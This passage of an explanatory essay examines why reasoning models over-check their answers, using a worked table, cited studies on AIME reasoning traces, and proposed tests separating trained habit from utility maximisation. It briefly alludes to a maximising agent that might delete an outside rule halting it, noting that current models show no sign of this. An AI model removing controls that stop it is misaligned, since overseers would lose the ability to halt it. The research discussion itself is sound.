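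| Type of question | Right before the check | Gained by correcting wrong answers | Lost by overturning right answers | Right after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 12 points | 2.4 points | 69.6% |
| Easy | 90% | 3 points | 3.6 points | 89.4% |

The same check is well worth making on the hard questions but slightly harmful on the easy ones, even if tokens are free. A model that could estimate how uncertain its answer was would check only when checking was likely to help.

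*Know When to Stop* (2026) offers some evidence about what unproductive checking looks like. It examines the model Nemotron-4B's reasoning in 960 attempts at problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, with 32 attempts at each problem. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the model redid calculations more often per hundred words and made more remarks that something it had just derived was impossible. Both differences remained when the paper compared attempts of similar length.

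The paper suggests that much of this self-examination leads the reasoning in the wrong direction. That may be true, but harder problems could produce the same pattern. A model struggling with a hard problem will make more mistakes and recheck its work more often, and comparing attempts of equal length doesn't rule this out. To tell whether the checking causes the mistakes, researchers would have to stop the same attempts at different points and compare the answers.

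### How training could produce the habit

A training method that rewards correct answers and ignores length does not penalize a model for the extra text it writes when checking. Suppose half of the training questions are hard and half are easy, as in the table. A model that checks every answer gains 9.6 percentage points on the hard questions and loses 0.6 on the easy ones, for an average gain of 4.5 points. Training would therefore strengthen the habit of checking everything, unless the model also learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. The model might then keep re-checking simple sums after training, without valuing certainty at all.

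This is only a possible explanation, but a survey of research on the inner workings of reasoning models gives it some support. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models have internal signals of whether an answer is correct, but do not reliably use them to stop early. A good maximiser would use such information. The survey also reports that overthinking often begins when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning. This finding fits either account, because a second look would make sense for any careful reasoner in that situation.

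If re-checking is a trained habit, further training should be able to change it, as it did for the model that learned to stop after eight inspections. *Know When to Stop* proposes to give credit or blame to separate segments of the reasoning, to discourage self-examination that leads to wrong answers and keep the kind that catches errors. A flat penalty on length would discourage both. *Dynamic Rollout Editing* also works during training, on the attempts that a model produces.

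Researchers can also intervene while a model is reasoning, without changing its training. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* proposes ending the reasoning once it has settled. The survey describes experiments that alter a model's internal activity as it works. Shifting that activity away from reflection and towards the pattern associated with carrying out a step can suppress excessive deliberation. An outside rule that ends the reasoning resembles the program that halts the paperclip agent at a credence of 0.95, but these models have shown no sign of trying to delete the rule.

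### Whether these systems maximise anything

Nobody has shown that a language model is an expected-utility maximiser. A model can write that it wants to be sure, and then check its answer again, without having a utility function that values certainty or success. It could be imitating the many people in its training text who check their work. The reinforcement-learning agents do have an explicit reward to maximise, but some explored too little or too long because of the particular formula that governed their exploration.

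The reasoning models also differ from the endless checker in that they commit to an answer and stop, though often rather late. A maximiser that lost nothing by reasoning further, and could always lower its doubt a little, would use every token it had. The models may stop because they follow a habit with a natural end, or because something in their training acts like a small penalty on tokens. The length of the reasoning alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

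A better test would vary whether the model can act on what a check finds. Researchers could give a model a bounded task, such as listing exactly 32 items, with spare tokens and a tool for checking the list. In some trials the model could still correct the list, and in others it would be told that the list was final. A maximiser whose only goal was a correct list would have no reason to check a final one. If the model checked both lists equally often, habit would be the better explanation. If it checked only the list it could still correct, and checked less as each check used more resources, its behaviour would look more like the theory's account, in which an agent weighs the expected benefit of a check against the resources it uses.
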